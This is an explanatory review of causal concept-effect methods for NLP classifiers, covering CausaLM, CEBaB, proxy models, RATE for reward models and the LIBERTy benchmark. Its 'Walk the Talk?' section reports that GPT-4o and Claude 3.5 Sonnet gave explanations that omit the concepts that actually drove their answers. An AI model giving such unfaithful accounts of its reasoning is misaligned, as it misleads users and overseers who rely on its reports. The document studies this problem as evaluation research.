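The result also depends on the control concepts, which BERT has to keep. If forgetting Trump also makes BERT forget harsh adjectives, TReATE will count the effect of the adjectives as an effect of Trump. Feder and colleagues say that different control concepts will probably give different estimates, and that analysts have to choose them based on their assumptions about how concepts produce the text.

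CausaLM varied the controls only for topics, which an algorithm had extracted from the reviews as groups of words that occur together. Nobody can delete a topic from a review and leave a readable text, so these experiments have no reference effect to compare the estimates with. The estimates still look sensible. On the aggressive data, a film-related topic had an effect of 0.605 for film reviews and 0.492 for DVDs, but only 0.267 for kitchen appliances. Adding a second control topic changed the estimates for film reviews only slightly, from 0.207 to 0.190 on the balanced data, from 0.260 to 0.247 on the gentle data and from 0.605 to 0.607 on the aggressive data, but this test covered only one extra topic and one kind of review.

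The paper gives no estimates without the control task for adjectives, gender and race, although comparing such estimates with the reference effects could have shown whether the task helps. EEEC may not be a good dataset for testing this, since Feder and colleagues' sampling does not link gender and race. In the aggressive version, gender is correlated with the mood, which no control task protected. BERT evidently kept the mood information anyway, since the classifier still recognised the mood in 97% of balanced sentences.

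Some concepts can't be controlled for. In an example about clinical notes, a patient's depression leads the doctor to recommend a treatment. BERT can't forget the depression while keeping all the information about the recommendation, so TReATE includes the indirect effect through the recommendation.

### Removing a concept and switching it

TReATE measures how a model's prediction changes when a concept is removed. For adjectives, the reference effect measures the same thing, because the counterfactual review has no adjectives. For gender and race, the reference effect measures a switch, from Sara to Dan or from Sara to Nia. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that English sentences about a person can hardly avoid gender, since "he" and "she" indicate it. They take the close match in the table as a sign that TReATE works for switches too.

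The match is stranger than the paper suggests, because forgetting a concept should often have half the effect of switching it. This holds on average when both versions of a sentence are equally common and the score without the concept lies between their two scores. Suppose a classifier gives "joy" 0.6 for a sentence about Sara and 0.4 for the same sentence about Dan, so switching gender moves the score by 0.2. If both versions get 0.5 with gender forgotten, forgetting moves each score by 0.1. If both get 0.55, forgetting moves the score for Sara's sentence by 0.05 and for Dan's by 0.15, which still averages 0.1.

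On the balanced gender data, where the switch has an effect of 0.086, a perfect removal should therefore give about half that, 0.043, but TReATE gives 0.125. Chance disagreement between the two classifiers could explain part of the difference, as could other information that BERT lost along with gender. In the aggressive data, women and men are not equally common within each mood, so the ratio could be quite different. Some of the agreement for gender and race may thus come from errors that happen to offset each other, a problem the adjective results don't have.

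Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, later proposed a way to switch a concept inside the representation. They split a text's vector into a small part from which a linear classifier can predict the concept and a remainder from which it can't. The remainder stays as it is. To turn a sentence about a woman into one about a man, they replace the small part with the value that a linear regression, fitted only on texts about men, predicts from the remainder:

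new part = W · remainder + b

The same classifier can then score both the original vector and the new one, so differences between separately trained classifiers don't affect the estimate. The method can also show which value of a concept matters, for instance which of several groups a classifier treats differently. To test this, the researchers added a concept with more than two values to EEEC. Like INLP, the method changes only what a linear classifier could detect, so any nonlinearly encoded trace of the old value stays in the vector.

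## Tests against edited and simulated texts, 2022–2026

CausaLM's reference effects came from reviews with the adjectives deleted and from template sentences. A harder test needs pairs of ordinary texts that differ in one concept. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write such pairs for *CEBaB*, expanding 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable to 15,089 texts. The team included Amir Feder and Roi Reichart, who had both worked on CausaLM.

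Each edit changes what a review says about food, service, ambiance or noise. The new value is positive, negative or "unknown", meaning the review no longer gives an opinion on that aspect. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five crowdworkers then labelled every text, and a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value for 99% of the edits.

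With such pairs, a concept's effect on a classifier can be measured by comparing its predictions for the two texts. Changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised human readers' star ratings by an average of 1.84 and a BERT classifier's predicted ratings by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the classifier seems to give service more weight than people do.

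### Scoring the explanation methods

For a review x and its edited version x′, the reference effect is the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), f(x′) − f(x). Here f(x) is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without seeing x′. Its ICaCE error over n pairs is

error = (1/n) Σᵢ dist(f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ), estimateᵢ)

Abraham and colleagues use three distances to compare an estimated effect with the reference effect. L2 (straight-line) distance reflects both direction and size. Cosine distance reflects only direction, from 0 (same) to 2 (opposite), and the norm difference reflects only size. If the reference effect across three classes is (−0.4, 0, 0.4), the estimate (−0.2, 0, 0.2) has a cosine distance of 0, but its L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.28. The estimate (0.4, 0, −0.4) has a norm difference of 0 and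 a cosine distance of 2. This reversed direction could not have been detected from CausaLM's averages because they are unsigned.

These are the errors for a BERT classifier that predicts one to five stars:

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ConExp | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
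| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The first row is a simple baseline that picks another real review with the aspect labels the edited review should have, and uses the classifier's output on that review. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label. No method is best on all three distances, but the baseline has the lowest average, slightly below S-Learner's.

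CausaLM did worse than ConExp, the correlational baseline, on every distance, and it was no better than a random guess at estimating the size of effects. The test arguably put CausaLM at a disadvantage, because it can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, whereas about 39% of the edit pairs in CEBaB switch an aspect between positive and negative. It also gives the same estimate for a review and an aspect whatever the requested change. If a review doesn't mention the food, adding praise and adding a complaint should push the rating in opposite directions, and one estimate can't match both. The baseline, S-Learner and ConExp all take the requested change into account. Abraham and colleagues also set λ, the weight of forgetting, to 0.1 instead of CausaLM's original 1, which may have left more of the concept in the representation.

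INLP has the same two handicaps, so the defence doesn't explain why it beat CausaLM on L2 and cosine after doing far worse in CausaLM's own experiments. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP benefits from intervening on the original model, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. This fits the worry that CausaLM partly measures disagreement between two separately trained classifiers.

### Learning from counterfactual texts

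None of those methods trained on the edited reviews. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, did use them, to train a second model P that imitates the classifier N. Given a review x, P learns to output N(x). Given x plus a special token that stands for a change such as "service becomes positive", P learns to output N(x′), the classifier's answer to the edited review. Once P has learned this, nobody needs x′ any more, and the estimated effect is

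P(x; token) − N(x)

A second version uses no token. It reserves part of the network's internal activations for each aspect. To make the service positive, it copies in the "service" part from another review with good service. P receives no other information about the change, so it has to learn to store what matters about service in that part.

When trained on human edits, the token version had errors of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.24 for BERT on L2, cosine and norm difference, compared with 0.74, 0.59 and 0.44 for the best earlier results by any method. Some of this gain may come from learning how crowdworkers edit, since crowdworkers also wrote the test pairs. But the token version still reached 0.63, 0.46 and 0.39 when Wu and colleagues replaced the edits with other reviews that had the right labels. S-Learner hardly improved when given the human edits as extra data, so the imitation training itself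 seems to matter.

Each classifier needs its own proxy, which makes comparing many models more work. Wu and colleagues found that the proxies predict star ratings about as well as the classifiers they imitate, so a developer could also deploy a proxy in place of the original.

A counterfactual text can be used to test any classifier, and by 2023 language models could write one. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review while holding the confounding concepts fixed. Mediators, the concepts that the treated concept changes, may vary if the analyst is measuring a total effect but must stay fixed for a direct effect. This choice makes no difference in CEBaB's causal graph because its four aspects don't influence one another.

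ChatGPT's error, averaged over the three distances and five classifiers, was 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. T5, a much smaller model that Gat and colleagues trained on human edits, had a slightly lower average error of 0.28. The CEBaB baseline averaged 0.58.

Because generating text is slow, Gat and colleagues also trained a matching model to place a review close to ChatGPT's correct rewrites of it and far from rewrites that change the wrong aspect. To explain a prediction, the model finds the nearest real review with the desired value. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generation, but its error was 0.52, only a little better than the baseline. The error fell to 0.09 when the candidates included the human-written counterfactuals, so the main problem was evidently a shortage of good matches.

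Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum requirement for explanations called order-faithfulness, which means that a method ranks one concept change above another exactly when its causal effect is larger. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet this requirement if the approximate texts get the right prediction on average, though a language model's edits may not satisfy that condition. They also prove that a method using only correlations fails the requirement for some data and some model.

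### Rewriting twice

Language models asked to change one attribute of a text may also tidy up the rest. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *RATE* while studying reward models, whose scores for a chatbot's responses guide its training. To measure how a single attribute affects the score, they had GPT-4o rewrite responses to change only that attribute.

In one test the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly matter to a reward model. A review full of typos, beginning "It wsa great", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great" and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE instead rewrites the rewrite so that it starts with a vowel again, then compares the two rewrites. The second rewrite began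 "It was great" and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is 0.

For a response y that has the attribute, with R for the reward and Re(y, w) for a rewrite that sets the attribute to w, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is unbiased under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their contribution to the reward must add to the attribute's contribution without interacting with it.

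Reber and colleagues took reviews that start with a vowel and put typos into a growing share of their words. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference between group means (the same quantity as ConExp) became increasingly negative.

On real reward models, the difference between group means gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' supposed preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of correlated data. NCSOFT built one of the models to correct several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. RATE's estimates suggest that the newer model improved less than it appeared to and may have started to penalise complexity.

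I expect the first assumption is least likely to hold for length itself, though, because shortening an answer can delete details that lengthening it won't restore.

### Do stated reasons match the effects?

*Walk the Talk?* uses concept effects to check language models' explanations of their own answers. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and edits the question to remove or swap each one. The model under test answers every version 50 times. A concept's effect is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the edit, so 0 means no change. The researchers then count how often the model's explanations cite that concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and citation rates across the concepts in a question, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

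| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each column is based on 30 questions, and the 90% intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on social bias, 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Individual cases are more informative, such as a question that describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers and their tasks had an effect of 0.03, but its explanations always cited the tasks and never the wealth.

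GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said the question was ambiguous. Without the references to wealth, the question was no less ambiguous, but GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. The researchers think that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations leave this out. In a medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never cited the patient's mental status on arrival, although this concept had the largest effect on its answer (0.32).

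These tests compare an original question with a single rewrite, so they lack RATE's protection against the side effects of rewriting. In the bake-sale question, however, editing the activity the men had signed up for changed the answers by only 0.03 to 0.04, which suggests that rewriting alone had little effect on them. The researchers acknowledge that the method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

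### Texts from a known causal model

Human edits only approximate the counterfactual, since nobody knows what the reviewer would have written if the food had been better. Toker and colleagues therefore used structural causal models to generate the texts for LIBERTy, a benchmark released in January 2026. In its three data sets, a classifier predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, a disease from medical forum posts, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements.

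Equations first determine the concepts. For nurses, the department is a number from 0 to 3:

department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise)

with anything outside that range set to the nearest end. Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, race is a code from 0 to 3, and a department of 1 means intensive care and 2 psychiatry. Take a male nurse with race code 0 and a noise term of 0.7. The sum is 1.6, so he works in psychiatry. Setting gender to female and keeping the noise gives 1.1, which moves the nurse to intensive care.

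GPT-4o then writes both interviews from the resulting concept values, using the same persona and template, with no randomness in its choice of words. The reference effect of gender is a total effect because it includes the effect of the new department. In Goyal and colleagues' original model, no concept causes another, so an intervention on one does not change the others.

Toker and colleagues report the ICaCE error, averaged over the three distances, and a score for order-faithfulness. This score is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two concept changes to the same text raises the probability of a class more. Each class is compared separately, and a perfect score is 1.

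The first two columns of numbers below show averages over all the data sets and five explained models. LEACE, a newer linear erasure method in the same family as INLP, ran only on the disease data and three fine-tuned models, because removing a concept makes sense for a symptom but not for a person's age. The last two columns compare all the methods on that subset, using averages of the published scores.

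| Method | Error, all | Order, all | Error, LEACE subset | Order, LEACE subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LEACE | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuned matching picks similar texts using a DeBERTa model trained on the same prediction task. It has an advantage when the explained model is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and its error in that case is 0.16. When the explained model is GPT-4o, its error is 0.48, compared with 0.58 for generated counterfactuals.

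Matching also did best at ranking whole concepts by their average effect, the global use CaCE was designed for. A method that combines TCAV's concept vectors with Shapley values, a formula for dividing credit, put 33% to 45% of concept pairs in the right order on the three data sets, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

### Why generated counterfactuals lost

Generated counterfactuals had roughly half the error of matching on CEBaB, but more error than matching on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues argue that the CEBaB result was partly a test of imitation, since crowdworkers made small edits to short reviews and a language model given the same task makes similar edits. In LIBERTy, the reference text follows the equations. The editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, would have to predict that changing a particular nurse's gender also moves that nurse to intensive care. Matching only has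 to find a text generated by the same process, in which the concepts already occur in the right combinations.

This explanation is plausible, but the prompts don't clearly support it. Toker and colleagues tested four prompts on the job applications and call the one that distinguishes confounders from mediators the best. In their own results, the "Fix All" prompt did better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 instead of 0.54. This difference is too small to change the overall ranking. Despite its name, the printed version of "Fix All" allows Gemini to adjust related concepts.

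Side effects of rewriting could also have contributed, since GPT-4o wrote the original texts and Gemini edited them, and the eight methods compared did not include RATE's double rewriting. However, generated counterfactuals had the lowest error of any method, 0.43, for GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants.

### GPT-4o and demographic concepts

The same pairs show how much a concept changes each model's predictions. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, for a maximum of 2, and compare this sum with the concept's effect on the true label in the simulated data.

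| Task and concept | GPT-4o | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants: race | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Job applicants: gender | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| Job applicants: age | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| Violence: race | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Violence: gender | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Violence: age | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| Violence: department | 1.203 | 1.232 |
| Violence: type of licence | 0.279 | 0.572 |

Most demographic concepts affect GPT-4o's predictions less than they affect the true label. But a job applicant's socioeconomic status affects the predictions slightly more (0.237 against 0.209), and race in the violence task affects them much more. Toker and colleagues attribute the low values to post-training meant to reduce bias. That may be right, but a nurse's type of licence, which is not an especially sensitive subject, also has a weak effect on GPT-4o's predictions. GPT-4o was never trained on the simulated data,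 so it could not have learned how much each concept matters there.

In the violence task, some of race's strong effect on GPT-4o's predictions (0.724) probably comes from the nurse's department, such as psychiatry or the emergency room. The scores measure total effects, and in the simulation a nurse's race influences the department, which itself has a very strong effect on the predictions. The published scores don't separate this from race's direct effect, which would have to be measured with the department held fixed. The prompt also listed race among the factors linked to violence.

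LIBERTy's texts are synthetic, and people might express the same concepts differently. Human annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts overall but only 84.7% in the job applications, and a model can't react to a change that the text doesn't express. The explained models are old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other four are much smaller. Toker and colleagues also didn't test CausaLM. The closest method they tried, LEACE, doesn't retrain the language model and has no control concepts to protect, so its poor score is only indirect evidence about CausaLM.
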